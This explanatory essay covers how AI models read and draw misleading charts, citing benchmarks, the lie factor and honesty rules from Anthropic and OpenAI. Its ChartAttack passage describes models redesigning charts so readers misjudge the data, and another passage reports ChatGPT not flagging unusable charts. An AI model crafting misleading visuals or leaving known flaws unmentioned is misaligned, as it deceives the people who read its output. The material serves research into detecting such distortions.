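# Training models to judge outputs by how humans will perceive them

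## What it means to judge an output by how people will see it

AI models make charts, web pages, slides and pictures for people to look at, and they also check ones made by others. Judging an output by how people will see it means asking what a viewer will take away from it, which is a separate question from whether the code runs or the numbers are right. A model can get this wrong because it works from different material than the viewer does. For example, it may read the data file behind a chart, while the viewer sees only the bars. Work on the problem draws on research into misleading charts, visual illusions, lookalike characters and manipulative interfaces, and on systems built to predict what people perceive.

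### The GPT-5 launch charts

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI presented its new language model GPT-5 in a livestream, using bar charts to compare its test scores with those of older models. The data visualization site FlowingData pointed out that on a chart of coding scores, the bars for 69.1% and 30.8% were the same height, and the bar for 52.8% was taller than both. On a later chart of results from a deception test, the bar for 50.0 was shorter than the bar for 47.4.

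A bar chart relies on one rule, which is that height is proportional to value, with the same constant for every bar. If two bars have heights h₁ and h₂ and stand for the values v₁ and v₂, then h₁/h₂ has to equal v₁/v₂. Landymore, in *GPT-5 Launch Demo Plagued With Catastrophically Dumb Errors*, reported which model each bar stood for, and put the GPT-5 bar at nearly twice the height of the bar for o3, an earlier OpenAI model. Against the rule, the coding chart comes out like this:

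| Model | Score on the label | Correct height (o3 = 1) | Height on the slide (o3 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30.8% | 0.45 | 1 |
| o3 | 69.1% | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 52.8% | 0.76 | nearly 2 |

OpenAI corrected the charts in its blog post, but the originals remained in the livestream recording. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called the episode "a mega chart screwup from us" and blamed human error, so the slides are not evidence of how well GPT-5 draws charts. They are useful here because their fault is easy to state.

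### Data, rendered output and belief

The coding slide involves three separate things: the data (the scores), the rendered output, and the belief a viewer forms on looking at it. The rendered output is what appears on the screen or page, as distinct from the code, data or character codes that produce it. A viewer who glanced at the slide could easily have thought that the GPT-5 score on that bar beat o3's, when it was 16 points lower. Anyone who read the labels would have seen that it was lower, and would probably have wondered what had happened.

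In this case the fault arose between the data and the rendering, because the bars did not match the numbers. Faults between the rendering and the reader's belief are harder to catch. If a designer starts the vertical axis at 48, the bar for a score of 52 is twice as tall as the bar for a score of 50. Every bar matches the printed scale, but a hurried reader can still greatly overestimate the difference.

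Each of the usual checks misses one of these faults. Comparing the printed labels with the spreadsheet won't catch wrong bars if the labels are correct, and measuring the bars against the axis won't catch the problem with the chart whose axis starts at 48. To catch both, a checker has to work out what a viewer would conclude and compare that with the data. A viewer who noticed that the bars on the deception chart didn't match their numbers still couldn't tell from the slide alone which to trust.

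### What a model has to go on, and what a person has

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. In the usual design, software cuts the image into small square patches, and a neural network called an image encoder turns each patch into a list of numbers. A smaller network converts those lists into the format the language model uses for pieces of words, so the language model can process the picture and the question as one sequence and write its answer piece by piece. Developers train these systems on very large collections of images paired with text, such as captions, documents, and questions with answers. Much of what a VLM can report about a picture therefore depends on what people have written about pictures. Caption writers mostly name what is there and seldom mention what they noticed first or misread.

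Patches limit how much detail an encoder can capture. An encoder that accepts a 336 by 336 pixel image, in patches 14 pixels wide, works with 24 × 24 = 576 patches. A slide 1,920 pixels wide has to shrink almost sixfold to fit, which reduces a five-pixel difference between two bars to less than one pixel. Newer models capture finer detail by accepting larger images or processing them tile by tile, but they still have a limit.

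Often the model has no image of the output. When it writes a chart as code, it has the numbers and the drawing instructions, but another program has to run them to produce the picture, and the model doesn't see that picture unless someone gives it a screenshot. With a web page, it may have the page structure, which is a nested list of headings, buttons and links. "Accept" and "Decline" can appear at the same level in that list even if their sizes on the screen differ. With text, it has character codes. The Latin letter "a" and the Cyrillic letter that looks like it have different codes, so software treats them as unrelated symbols, although most fonts draw them identically.

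A person sees the output on a screen, usually only briefly. Someone watching a livestream may get a few seconds with a slide while a presenter talks over it, which is enough to take in the shape of a chart and perhaps one or two of its labels. Viewing distance also affects what they can read. On an eye chart, normal vision means being able to read letters that span about 5 arcminutes, a twelfth of a degree. A label 2 millimetres high spans about 14 arcminutes from half a metre away, which is comfortable to read. From five metres it spans only 1.4, so nobody with ordinary eyesight can read it, even though the characters in the file are the same.

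People also read by habit. They take a taller bar to mean a larger amount, blue underlined words to be a link, and, if they read English, the top left of a page to be its beginning. Designers who follow these habits can leave much unexplained, but a design that breaks them will mislead some readers even if it includes an explanatory note.

A model and a viewer can each notice things the other misses. A model with the source code can read a label that is too small for anyone in the room to read. But it can miss that two labels overlap, because the overlap isn't written in any line of the code, while someone looking at the screen would see it at once. This difference between what a model reads in an output and what people see in it is called a perception gap.

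### Actual features, apparent features and two targets

An actual feature is a property an image has when someone measures it, while an apparent feature is a property it seems to have to most people who look at it. The two usually agree, but they differ in the Müller-Lyer illusion, where two lines of the same length end in small fins that point inward on one line and outward on the other. Most people see one line as longer, so unequal length is an apparent feature even though the actual lengths are equal.

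The GPT-5 slide was not an illusion in this sense, because GPT-5's bar for 52.8% really was taller than o3's, and viewers who saw it as taller were right. Any mistake they made was in taking the height as a guide to the score. This matters for testing because "Which bar is taller?", "Which model scored higher?" and "Which model will a viewer think scored higher?" are different questions about the same picture. When GPT-5 and o3 are compared on the coding slide, the answer to the first question is GPT-5, the answer to the second is o3, and the answer to the third is probably GPT-5 if the viewer is in a hurry.

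Anyone who scores a model on such questions has to choose whether to compare its answers with the facts or with human answers. For question i, let mᵢ be the model's answer, fᵢ the answer that data or measurement gives, and hᵢ the answer that most people give, right or wrong. Accuracy is the share of questions on which mᵢ = fᵢ, and match with human answers is the share on which mᵢ = hᵢ.

Suppose a test has 100 questions with two possible answers each, and the majority's answer is right on 60 and wrong on 40. A model that answers every question correctly scores 100% on accuracy and 60% on match with the majority, and a model that always gives the majority's answer scores the reverse. Training can't get a model to 100% on both, because on the 40 questions the majority gets wrong, the correct answer never matches the majority's.

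The two targets are easy to confuse because they coincide on ordinary images. If only 5 of the 100 questions fool people, the model that measures everything and has learned nothing at all about human perception still matches human answers 95% of the time. A high match score on such a test is nearly worthless as evidence that the model can predict what people see. (Majorities also hide how far people disagree among themselves, which is a matter for agreement statistics.)

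Whether a model should report a measurement or predict what people will perceive depends on the question. An engineer who asks whether two parts in a drawing have the same length wants the measurement, but a designer who asks whether two columns on a page will look the same width wants to know how people will see them. A model that gives the designer only pixel counts hasn't answered the question.

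### Seeing as people do, knowing how they see, and using it

A model might make the same visual judgments as people, reporting that one line in the Müller-Lyer figure is longer than the other. Or it might correctly report that the lines are equal and also be able to predict that most people will call one longer. Using such predictions when producing an output is a third ability, which a model may lack even if it has either of the others.

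A designer can predict how other people will see a chart without seeing it that way themselves. In Europe, roughly one man in twelve has some difficulty telling red from green. A designer with ordinary colour vision can predict that a red line and a green line on the same chart will look alike to some readers, whether or not the designer then changes the colours.

A model could predict how people will see an image either by sharing their perceptual errors or by knowing about those errors without sharing them. A model that shares the errors should keep making the right predictions for images that nobody has written about, but it will give wrong answers to anyone who wants a measurement. A model that only knows about the errors may have learned from textbooks that the lines in a famous figure are equal and that people think otherwise, yet be unable to predict how people will see an unfamiliar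 figure. For most purposes, knowing without sharing looks like the better aim, because the model can then tell an engineer how long a line is and a designer how long it will look. That holds only if the knowledge carries over to new images, which developers have to test.

People, too, can know how an audience will perceive something and fail to use that knowledge. Whoever prepared the launch slides presumably knew that an audience reads a taller bar as a higher score, but the charts went out anyway. A model could likewise explain, when asked, how a cut-off axis exaggerates a difference, and then cut off the axis in its own plotting code when asked only for a chart. Tests that ask a model about finished images would miss this, so an evaluator has to look at what the model makes when nobody has mentioned perception.

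### Where honesty comes in

An output can leave people with a false belief even if every statement in it is true, and the companies that train large models have written rules that cover this. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the character and values that Anthropic wants its AI model Claude to have, and Anthropic also uses it in training. Its definition of deception includes false impressions that Claude intentionally creates through technically true statements or selective framing. A correctly labeled chart would fit this description if its axis were chosen to mislead.

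OpenAI's counterpart is the *Model Spec*, its public description of how its models should behave. In the edition of 27 October 2025, OpenAI said that, by default, its models should not mislead "the user, developer, or third parties". It ruled out both untrue statements and "deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth". The mention of third parties matters for anything visual, since the person who requests a chart is seldom the only one who looks at it.

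OpenAI has since replaced that edition. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (29 October 2026) reorganized the company's guidance around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Another value, care, includes attending to the circumstances of the people the work affects, who surely include the readers of a chart.

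The change seems to be more in arrangement than in substance. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version with the previous one and judged them "philosophically and practically similar". In one passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". This warning bears on perception because predicting what viewers will believe differs from predicting what they will like, and a model that predicts only what they will like will make charts that look good but may mislead.

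Rules of this sort describe an aim, and OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). Earlier, in March, *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presented tests that measure how well models follow it.

Both companies' wording depends on intent, so honesty requires more of a model that is better at predicting how people will see its output. Anthropic's rule covers impressions that the model creates on purpose, and OpenAI's 2025 text uses "intentionally" and "deliberately" in the same sentence. If a model cannot tell how a chart will look to people and the chart misleads someone, the model has made a mistake but has not lied by either standard. Once it can predict the misreading, leaving the chart unchanged and saying nothing comes much closer to deliberate withholding.

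In the 2025 text, OpenAI also asked its models to be forthright about their actions, especially anything "a reasonable user might find surprising or consequential". A model needs some idea of the user's likely reaction to apply that test. This partly answers the objection that the rule rewards ignorance, since a developer who never trains the ability ends up with a model that never breaks the rule.

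The prohibition on misleading people was also a default that explicit instructions could lift. OpenAI gave the example of a user who wants invented government statistics for a satirical article and so has no reasonable expectation of truth. By the same reasoning, a poster built around an optical illusion doesn't deceive people who came to see one. It is harder to judge a case where a client explicitly asks for a chart for investors with an axis that makes the sales figures look better. Under the 2025 text, the client's instruction could override the default, but OpenAI noted that using a model's outputs to mislead others may still break its separate usage policies.

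## Misleading charts and who misreads them

A misleader is a chart feature, such as a cut-off axis, that leads readers to a wrong conclusion. Researchers have catalogued more than 70 kinds in real charts, and people often fall for them. *Protecting multimodal large language models against misleading visualizations* (Tonglet, Tuytelaars and colleagues, 2025) gives human scores from two earlier tests. On CALVI, a test of critical chart reading, people answered 80% of questions correctly when the chart was sound and 39% when it was misleading. On CHARTOM, which pairs misleading charts with sound ones, the figures were 89% and 49%.

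AI models also misread misleading charts, but not always the same ones that people do. Anyone using a model in place of a human reader therefore needs to know which charts each misreads.

### How the main misleaders work

Most misleading chart designs work because people read them using habits that serve them well on ordinary charts. For example, people compare bars by their length, so a cut-off axis, like the earlier one that started at 48, misleads them.

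An inverted axis has its zero at the top. Readers take a falling line to mean a falling quantity, so they misread the direction of the change as well as its size. *Navigating the Mirage* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) reproduces a real chart of gun deaths in Florida on which the line drops sharply while deaths increase.

A dual-axis chart plots two series, one against a scale on the left and the other against a scale on the right. The designer can stretch or shift either scale, so where the lines cross depends on that choice and means nothing by itself. Readers nonetheless take a crossing to mean that one quantity has overtaken the other, and lines that run together as a sign that the two are connected.

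Perspective makes 3D effects misleading. Tilting a pie chart backwards enlarges the front slices and shrinks the back ones, and people judge the slices by the areas they see. If the pie has any thickness, the front slices also show their outer edge, which adds to their coloured area.

An uneven scale uses the same amount of space for steps of different sizes. Suppose the evenly spaced gridlines on a chart are labeled 0, 10, 20, 50 and 100. A rise from 10 to 20 then covers the same height as a rise from 50 to 100, so a series that goes 10, 20, 50, 100 makes a straight line. Readers who judge growth by steepness will think it is steady when it is speeding up.

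When a map shades regions by value, people expect the colours to progress in order, usually from light to dark, and similar colours to mean similar values. *Chart Deception in Vision–Language Models* (Mahbub, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to break these expectations. Rainbow colours make regions with similar values look very different, shades in a scrambled order hide which regions have higher values, and nearly identical shades hide real differences.

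### The lie factor

In 1983, Edward Tufte, a statistician known for books on chart design, proposed the "lie factor" to measure how much a chart distorts its data. It is the size of the effect shown in the chart divided by the size of the effect in the data, both expressed as relative changes. A chart that shows the change accurately has a lie factor of 1.

Suppose a bar chart shows the values 50 and 52 on an axis that starts at 48. The value increases by (52 − 50)/50 = 4%, but the bars are 2 and 4 units tall, so the height increases by (4 − 2)/2 = 100%. The lie factor is the increase on the chart divided by the increase in the data, or 100/4 = 25.

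More generally, if the axis starts at b and the bars stand for v₁ and v₂, the chart shows an increase of (v₂ − v₁)/(v₁ − b), while the increase in the data is (v₂ − v₁)/v₁. Dividing the first by the second gives

lie factor = v₁/(v₁ − b).

The second value cancels out, so the factor depends only on how much of the first bar the designer has cut off. Starting the axis at 40 instead of 48 lowers the factor from 25 to 5, and starting it at 0 lowers it to 1.

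The same definition applies to areas. If a designer makes a bubble's radius proportional to the value, doubling the value quadruples the bubble's area. The chart then shows a 100% increase as a 300% increase, which is a lie factor of 3.

The lie factor is an actual feature, in the previous section's sense, because a program can calculate it without knowing anything about readers. A person who checks the axis may not be misled even by a chart with a factor of 25. People also tend to underestimate differences in area, so a factor of 3 on a bubble chart probably overstates the false impression. The measure is hard to apply to colour scales or double axes, where there is no single size to compare. Cutting off an axis is also sometimes right, since a line chart of a patient's temperature that started at 0°C would make a dangerous fever look like a small change.

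### What the 2025 benchmarks found

Some tests of models on misleading charts measure resistance, the ability to answer a question about the data correctly despite the misleading feature. Others measure detection, the ability to recognise that a chart is misleading or name what is wrong with it. Three sizeable studies from 2025 tested resistance.

*Unmasking Deceptive Visuals* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) introduces Misleading ChartQA, a benchmark of 3,026 multiple-choice questions covering 21 misleaders, or ways a chart can mislead. Visualization experts wrote sample questions for 60 combinations of misleader and chart type, GPT-4o produced variations, and the experts and 20 doctoral students removed faulty ones. The wrong options include a trap, the answer someone would give if they trusted the picture, so the benchmark can distinguish models that are misled by the chart from models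 that make other errors.

The team tested 16 models on a sample of 605 questions. The best, InternVL2.5-78B, answered 47.95% correctly. GPT-4o answered 34.91% correctly and chose the trap on 38.44%, while random guessing would have given about 25% for each. On charts whose scales ran in an unconventional direction, the models chose the trap 67% of the time on average, which is too often for confusion alone to explain, so they were evidently relying on the shape of the picture.

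Tonglet and colleagues pooled 143 questions about misleading charts and 124 about sound ones, and gave them to 19 models released in 2023 and 2024. Average accuracy on the misleading charts was 26.4%, compared with 25.6% for random guessing, and was 23.8 points below the average on sound charts. The models weren't necessarily guessing, because a model that reads most charts competently but reliably gives the wrong answer that a misleading feature suggests can get the same score.

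In the third study, *The Perils of Chart Deception*, Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2025) made 800 sound charts and a misleading version of each from the same data. The sound chart serves as a control image, a version of the test image with the misleading element removed or reversed. Ten models gave over 16,000 responses on the 1,600 charts, using a seven-point scale that ran, for example, from a strong decrease to a strong increase. The team counted a model as misled by a design if its answers shifted significantly between the two versions. Inverted axes misled all ten models, and cut-off axes misled seven. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best and pointed out the inversion on 79 of the 100 inverted charts.

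Pairing the charts is an improvement because it holds the data and the question constant. But a change in answers is a crude measure of error. A model that gives the same wrong answer to both charts looks robust, and one that misreads the sound chart but happens to get the misleading one right looks misled.

### Remedies that go through the data

Tonglet and colleagues also compared six remedies on three mid-sized open models. One was to warn the model about the misleader. In three others, the model first extracted the axis labels, the data table or both from the chart, and was then given them as extra text. The last two removed the original chart. In one, a text-only model answered from the extracted table, and in the other, a program redrew the chart from that table with standard settings.

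Only the last two worked well. Answering from the table raised accuracy on misleading charts by 15.4 to 19.6 points, but lowered it on sound charts by up to 8.5 points because the extraction step lost or garbled some values. Redrawing raised accuracy on misleading charts by less, and the gain was significant for two of the three models, but it caused no significant loss on sound charts.

Extracting a chart's data into a table cannot help when the table keeps the chart's flaw. Chen and colleagues describe a bar chart of COVID-19 cases that Georgia's public health department published in 2020. The bars were sorted from highest to lowest instead of by date, which falsely suggested a decline. A table that listed the bars from left to right would suggest the same decline.

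The gains also seem to depend on the model and the test. When Zhang and colleagues tried the two remedies with a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on Misleading ChartQA, answering from the table raised accuracy by only 3.6 points and redrawing the chart lowered it by 1.3. Qwen3-VL-8B started at 45.57%, whereas all three models in the earlier study started below chance, so the remedies may have had fewer errors to correct.

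### What newer models can do

The 2025 scores are out of date. *GPT-5 Model Corrected GPT-4V's Chart Reading Errors, Not Prompting* (Yang and Chen, 2025) tested models on 107 chart questions that GPT-4V had got wrong, 25 of them from CALVI. GPT-5 beat GPT-4o by roughly 20 to 40 points, and changing the prompt made little difference. The CALVI questions remained hard for both models.

Zhang and colleagues tested more recent models on the 305 questions in the official test set of Misleading ChartQA. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 70.49% correctly and chose the trap answer on 19.34%. The best model of 2025 scored 47.95% on a different sample, but sampling could hardly explain a gap of more than 22 points.

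They also built a system, ChartCynics, that raised Gemini's score to 81.31%. One part inspects enlarged crops of the title, axes and legend without access to the question, so that the question can't influence what it finds. Another part extracts the text and numbers, and a third reconciles the two reports. With additional training, the small Qwen3-VL-8B reached 74.43% in this system, higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro alone.

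In July 2026, Mahbub and colleagues published a successor to the *Perils* study that adds misleading map colours and a better measure, the Deception Score. For each pair of charts, let G be the correct option on the seven-point scale, O the model's answer to the sound chart and M its answer to the misleading one. The score is the average of |M − G| − |O − G|, the extra error caused by the misleading design. If the correct option is 3 and the model answers 4 on the sound chart and 6 on the misleading one, the pair contributes 3 − 1 = 2. A model that is equally wrong on both charts scores zero, and its ordinary misreading shows up separately.

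GPT-4o scored 0.502 overall and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.099. GPT-4o's score varied widely with the type of distortion. It was 1.97 on inverted axes, nearly two steps on the scale, but only 0.02 on changes to a chart's proportions. As a remedy, the team had the models first write a structured description of the chart's axes, values and design, and then answer using both the description and the picture. This cut GPT-4o's score to 0.255 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's to 0.024, but the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash got slightly worse. In some cases Flash recorded in its description that the axis was inverted, but didn't use that information and answered from the falling line.

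### Detection lags behind

Models that read charts well can still be poor at saying which charts are misleading. Seto, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs have Visualization Literacy*, tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on 53 ordinary chart-reading questions, adapted from a standard test for people. They scored 80%, 91% and 94%, and each beat the published human average on at least 40 of the questions. (Claude's score may be too low, because the marking program expected a single letter and Claude tended to explain itself.)

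The team then showed the models charts from Misleading ChartQA, with a list of misleaders and their definitions, and asked which ones applied. All three did poorly overall, although Claude, the weakest at ordinary chart reading, did best. On 285 control images, Claude reported 250 misleaders, GPT-5.2 Pro 418 and Gemini 625, or about one to two per chart. Some of these reports may have been correct, since a chart with one fault removed can still have others. The most common false alarm across the three models was that something was too small, a judgment that depends on the screen and the viewer's eyesight.

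Detection looks even harder on charts that people have posted online. *True (VIS) Lies* (Blasilli and Angelini, 2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-5.4, on 2,336 tweets with charts about COVID-19, half of them misleading. The models had to analyse each chart and judge whether it was misleading. Their judgements scored between 0.04 and 0.23 on the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

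Most of the 16 models flagged far too many charts. Gemma 3 labeled 99.7% of the charts misleading. GPT-5.4, the best of the models, caught 86% of the misleading charts, but only 56% of the charts it flagged were misleading. It therefore also flagged about two-thirds of the sound charts, often enough that a designer would soon stop reading the warnings.

The low scores are partly due to the material. Researchers had labeled the tweets for an earlier study, and their labels covered errors of reasoning, such as choosing a convenient time period, as well as errors of design. A chart that leaves out inconvenient months may have no visible flaw. Even so, the models wrote much the same kinds of explanation for sound charts as for misleading ones, so the labels probably don't explain all of the low scores.

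### Being right about the data and wrong about the reader

These studies measure different abilities, and few of them have human answers to compare with the models'.

| Study | What it tests | Human answers for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Resistance | None on the same questions; the 39% they cite comes from CALVI |
| Tonglet and colleagues | Resistance | Averages from earlier studies |
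| Mahbub and colleagues, 2025 | Resistance, as a shift in answers | None |
| Yang and Chen | Ordinary reading and some resistance | None |
| Zhang and colleagues | Resistance | None |
| Mahbub and colleagues, 2026 | Resistance, as extra error | None |
| Seto and colleagues | Ordinary reading and detection | For ordinary reading only |
| Blasilli and Angelini | Detection | 11 experts, who rated rhetoric and intent |

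None of the detection results shows whether a model can predict which charts will mislead people. Seto and colleagues scored the models against a list of design faults, and the experts in *True (VIS) Lies* already knew that the charts were misleading when they rated them. A model could identify every cut-off axis without being able to predict which ones people would misread.

The resistance scores are no better a guide, because a model can resist a misleader by recovering the table behind the chart and answering from the numbers. Its answer then need not reflect how a person would read the chart. The clearest example is charts with double axes, for which Tonglet and colleagues cite an average human accuracy of 16.1%. A model that answered all of those questions correctly would agree with only about 16% of people's answers.

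The available comparisons suggest that a model that fails these tests can't substitute for a misled reader. On charts that misuse area to show values, people averaged 91.5% and the models 7.4%. On double axes, the models averaged 35.5%, which was better than people did. A designer who relied on those models' mistakes would get false alarms about areas and too few warnings about double axes. The human and model averages don't cover exactly the same questions, but a small mismatch couldn't explain the 84-point gap on area charts. *LegendBench* (2026) also cites CHART-6, which compares people and models on chart questions, as evidence that the two make systematically different errors.

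However, some evidence suggests that misleading charts affect models and people similarly. Tonglet and colleagues also showed their models four pairs of charts from an earlier study of people and asked for ratings from 1 to 6. On average, the misleading version shifted the models' ratings about as much as it had shifted people's. The team called the result preliminary because it had only four pairs. Similar averages could also come from quite different ways of reading the charts.

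There is reason to expect models and people to misread charts differently. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues, 2025) tested three fairly small models on simple scatter plots with 1 to 16 points. Two of the three often wrote out the coordinates of the points and then did arithmetic on them. Supplying the correct coordinates helped with questions about one or a few points, but it generally made answers worse when the question was about an overall pattern, such as a correlation. People tend to find the overall pattern easy to see, and many misleaders distort how it looks. Larger models may read charts differently, but there is no particular reason to expect a model that reads point by point to make the same mistakes as a person.

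Training a model to resist misleading charts may make it worse at predicting how people misread them. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a penalty of 2 for choosing the trap, which is the best available guess at what a misled reader would say. The model was therefore learning to avoid the answer it would need to give when predicting that reader's response. It may still be able to identify that answer, since the system also requires it to explain why the trap is wrong. Nobody has tested whether a model trained this way could estimate how many people would fall for the trap. The traps are also based on the designers' expectations of human error, which may be wrong for some charts.

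CHARTOM comes closer to what a designer needs. *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of research on how machines reason about people's mental states, reports that CHARTOM asks both what each chart shows and how far it will mislead people. The answers to the second question come from an experiment with 68 people, so a model can read a chart correctly and still misjudge how far it will mislead them.

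## Predicting how people will read a chart that a model draws

The models in the last section read charts that someone else had drawn. Models also draw charts, usually by writing plotting code. They decide where the axis starts, how to order the bars and which colours to use, often without instructions. To choose well, a model needs some idea of how readers will interpret the chart.

### What happens when models draw the charts

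In the worst case, someone asks a model to draw a misleading chart. *ChartAttack* (Ortiz-Barajas, Tonglet and colleagues, 2026) gave models a chart's data and formatting, together with a question about the chart and the correct answer. The models changed the chart's design but not its data, and predicted the wrong answer a reader would give. In a preliminary test, adding a warning against such distortions to the model's instructions made no difference.

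To test whether the charts misled people, the team recruited 48 participants online and split them into two equal groups. Both groups first answered questions about the same 25 non-misleading charts and scored 85.2% and 88.3%, so they read charts about equally well. They then answered questions about 30 bar and line charts. The control group saw non-misleading versions and got 88.3% right, while the other group saw misleading versions and got 71.9% right. After adjusting for differences such as education and first-round scores, the team estimated that the odds of a correct answer were about 73% lower with the misleading charts.

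The 16-point drop is much smaller than the 41-point drop on CALVI, the test of critical chart reading described earlier. One reason may be that the team kept only designs from which a careful reader could still recover the right answer, and suggested spending about a minute on each chart. Each of the 11 kinds of misleader appeared on only one to five charts, so the study can't show which kinds mislead people most.

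The wrong answers that the models wrote down are predictions of human error, but the team compared only people's accuracy, not which wrong answers they gave. When a misleading chart changed another model's answer from right to wrong, the new answer matched the prediction 29.5% of the time on one set of charts, and 11.3% and 19.6% on two others. Choosing misleaders at random lowered one model's accuracy by 22.7 points, nearly as much as the 25.3 points from choosing them deliberately. The models could evidently make charts misleading in many ways, but could only roughly predict what a reader would conclude from them.

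Models can also draw bad charts for people who want good ones. In *Vibe Visualizing*, Lee, Ward and colleagues (2026) had 20 people with no training in data or design use ChatGPT to chart data on films or cars. The participants produced 178 charts in 60 sessions. Three researchers with design experience judged 22 of the charts unusable and another 20 barely usable. The average chart had 1.89 design flaws, and the most common flaws were missing units (70 cases), labels that didn't suit the data (68) and truncated axes (50). Some of the truncated axes may have been harmless, since several tasks called for line charts or scatter plots, which don't always need axes that start at zero.

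Participants wrote down three to five insights per task, 180 to 300 in all, and only 11 were factually wrong. Ten of those 11 came from charts that the researchers had marked as flawed. None were copied from ChatGPT, so people had drawn the false conclusions themselves. Correct readings could also conflict. Two participants got line charts of film budgets and earnings that were nearly identical, except that one plotted yearly averages and the other yearly totals, and the charts showed opposite trends.

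Few of these problems were noticed during the sessions. Participants rated their satisfaction at 3.93 out of 5 and tried to verify the data only three times. ChatGPT did not flag any of the 42 unusable or barely usable charts as a problem, although it offered an optional improvement for 30 of them. Of participants' 16 attempts to remove clutter, 11 failed. Lee and colleagues had no group that made charts without AI, so participants may still have made better charts with ChatGPT than they would have with a spreadsheet. But if neither the user nor the model notices a bad chart, a separate check is needed to predict how people will misread it before it is shared.

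### When a cut-off axis reverses a comparison

Most research on chart reading ranks designs. It shows, for example, that people judge positions more accurately than angles, but not how large the error will be on a particular chart. *Computational Models of Visualization Perception* (Long, 2026) develops three models that make more specific predictions.

One of them covers bar charts with a cut-off axis. Its inputs are the data, the point where the axis starts and the comparison the reader wants to make. Suppose group A starts at a and rises by Δa, while group B starts at b and rises by Δb. If the designer cuts t off the bottom of the axis, every bar loses the same height, so the larger of the two rises still looks larger. Percentage growth is less safe. To someone judging by bar height, A's growth becomes Δa/(a − t), and the cut exaggerates growth more in the group with the shorter bars.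 If B starts higher, gains more and grows by a larger percentage, A will nonetheless appear to grow faster once

t > (a·Δb − b·Δa)/(Δb − Δa).

The lie factor measures how much a truncated axis exaggerates a single change, and this threshold is the point where the exaggeration makes a reader misjudge which of two changes is larger.

Long tested the model on 122 people, each of whom did one of four tasks. Among the 29 who compared percentage changes, cutting the axis past the threshold lowered the chance of a correct answer by 12.5 percentage points (95% interval 5.5 to 19.5). Smaller cuts made no clear difference. The 32 people who compared the rises themselves did about equally well wherever the axis started.

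The model predicts which of two groups a reader will wrongly choose, but not how many readers will make that error. The 12.5 points are only an average from one experiment. Participants had no time limit and took 18 seconds on average to compare percentage changes, so an audience that glances at a slide could do worse.

### Adding up the errors of single steps

Another of Long's models predicts the size of errors as well as their direction. It treats chart reading as a series of small steps, such as following a point across to the axis or finding the top of a curve. Each step has a bias, which is the average amount by which people miss in one direction, and a spread, which is how much their answers vary. For following a point to an axis, the model is

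answer ~ Normal(θ + β, α·d).

Here θ is the true position, β is the person's bias, d is the distance from the point to the axis, and α is how quickly that person's answers spread out with distance. A point twice as far from the axis therefore gives answers that vary twice as much. The model uses angles at the viewer's eye for all measurements, so results from one screen can apply to a screen of a different size or at a different distance.

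Long estimated the biases and spreads from 16 people, who did ten trials on each of five tasks. In one task, they marked the point that divides the area under a curve in half. They seemed to blend two guesses, one based on the area and one on the curve's peak, and to rely more on whichever was more accurate. The model weights each guess in inverse proportion to its mean squared error, so a guess with four times the error of the other gets a fifth of the total weight. On a lopsided curve, the blend pulls answers towards the peak. Blending fitted the data better than assuming that people used one method or the other on each trial.

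The harder test used a new kind of chart. Twenty other people first did ten trials of following a point to the axis, then estimated the average height of 60 points on a series of scatter plots. Long predicted their estimates from the first task alone, using six possible ways of combining the steps. One matched both the average and the spread of the answers, while the other five got the spread wrong. In the matching method, people gather the points onto an imaginary vertical line in the middle of the chart, take the mean, and carry it across to the axis.

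This is an impressive result for a model that wasn't fitted to the scatter plot answers, but the successful combination missed some unusually large errors and wasn't among the three that Long had registered in advance. Long added it to complete the set and says that the data did not influence the choice. Even so, one successful prediction out of six is weaker evidence than a single prediction that succeeds.

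The model also leaves out a major source of error, which is people misunderstanding the chart. The instructions in the first experiment told people exactly which steps to take, so the measurements capture how precisely they carried out those steps. Those measurements wouldn't predict that someone who sees a falling line on an inverted axis will think the quantity is falling.

### Neural networks trained on charts

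Measuring one step at a time is slow. A neural network might learn people's errors directly from examples, but what it learns depends on whose answers it is trained on. In *Can AI Mitigate Human Perceptual Biases?*, Geuy, Rising and colleagues (2023) trained a network to find the average height of a line chart, using 10,000 charts labeled with their true averages. On charts 100 pixels high, its estimates were off by about 0.3 pixels and did not tend to be too high or too low.

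Six people doing the same task placed the average too low on 86% of trials. When they could see the network's answer as a red line, with a little random error added, they still placed the average too low on 83%. The sample was small, but Xiong and colleagues had earlier found the same downward bias. Because the network had learned to match the true average rather than people's answers, a designer who used it as a stand-in for a reader would get no warning of an error that most readers make.

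Training on people's own answers can work better. Long cites Yang and colleagues, who trained networks on people's judgements of correlation in scatter plots. Some of the networks did about as well as the best earlier statistical formulas. Networks like these can predict both the size and the direction of an error, but they need many human answers. In the pilot by Geuy and colleagues, people gave only 90 estimates without the network's help, while the network trained on 10,000 examples.

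A network's errors also depend on how much its test charts differ from its training charts. Geuy and colleagues report that in earlier work on bar charts, networks became much less accurate when the data fell outside the training range or the bars were shorter. Training fits a network's answers to the examples but does little to constrain its answers to charts unlike any of them. People have no such training set, and their errors grow for other reasons, such as a point being farther from the axis. A network could therefore match people closely on familiar charts but fail on an unfamiliar one in a way that no person would.

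Networks and people can have different strengths, even on the charts the networks are trained for. Haehn and colleagues trained four types of network on five chart-reading tasks. The networks were better than people at estimating quantities from single marks, but people were much better at comparing the lengths of bars. The team concluded that such networks were not yet a good model of how people read charts.

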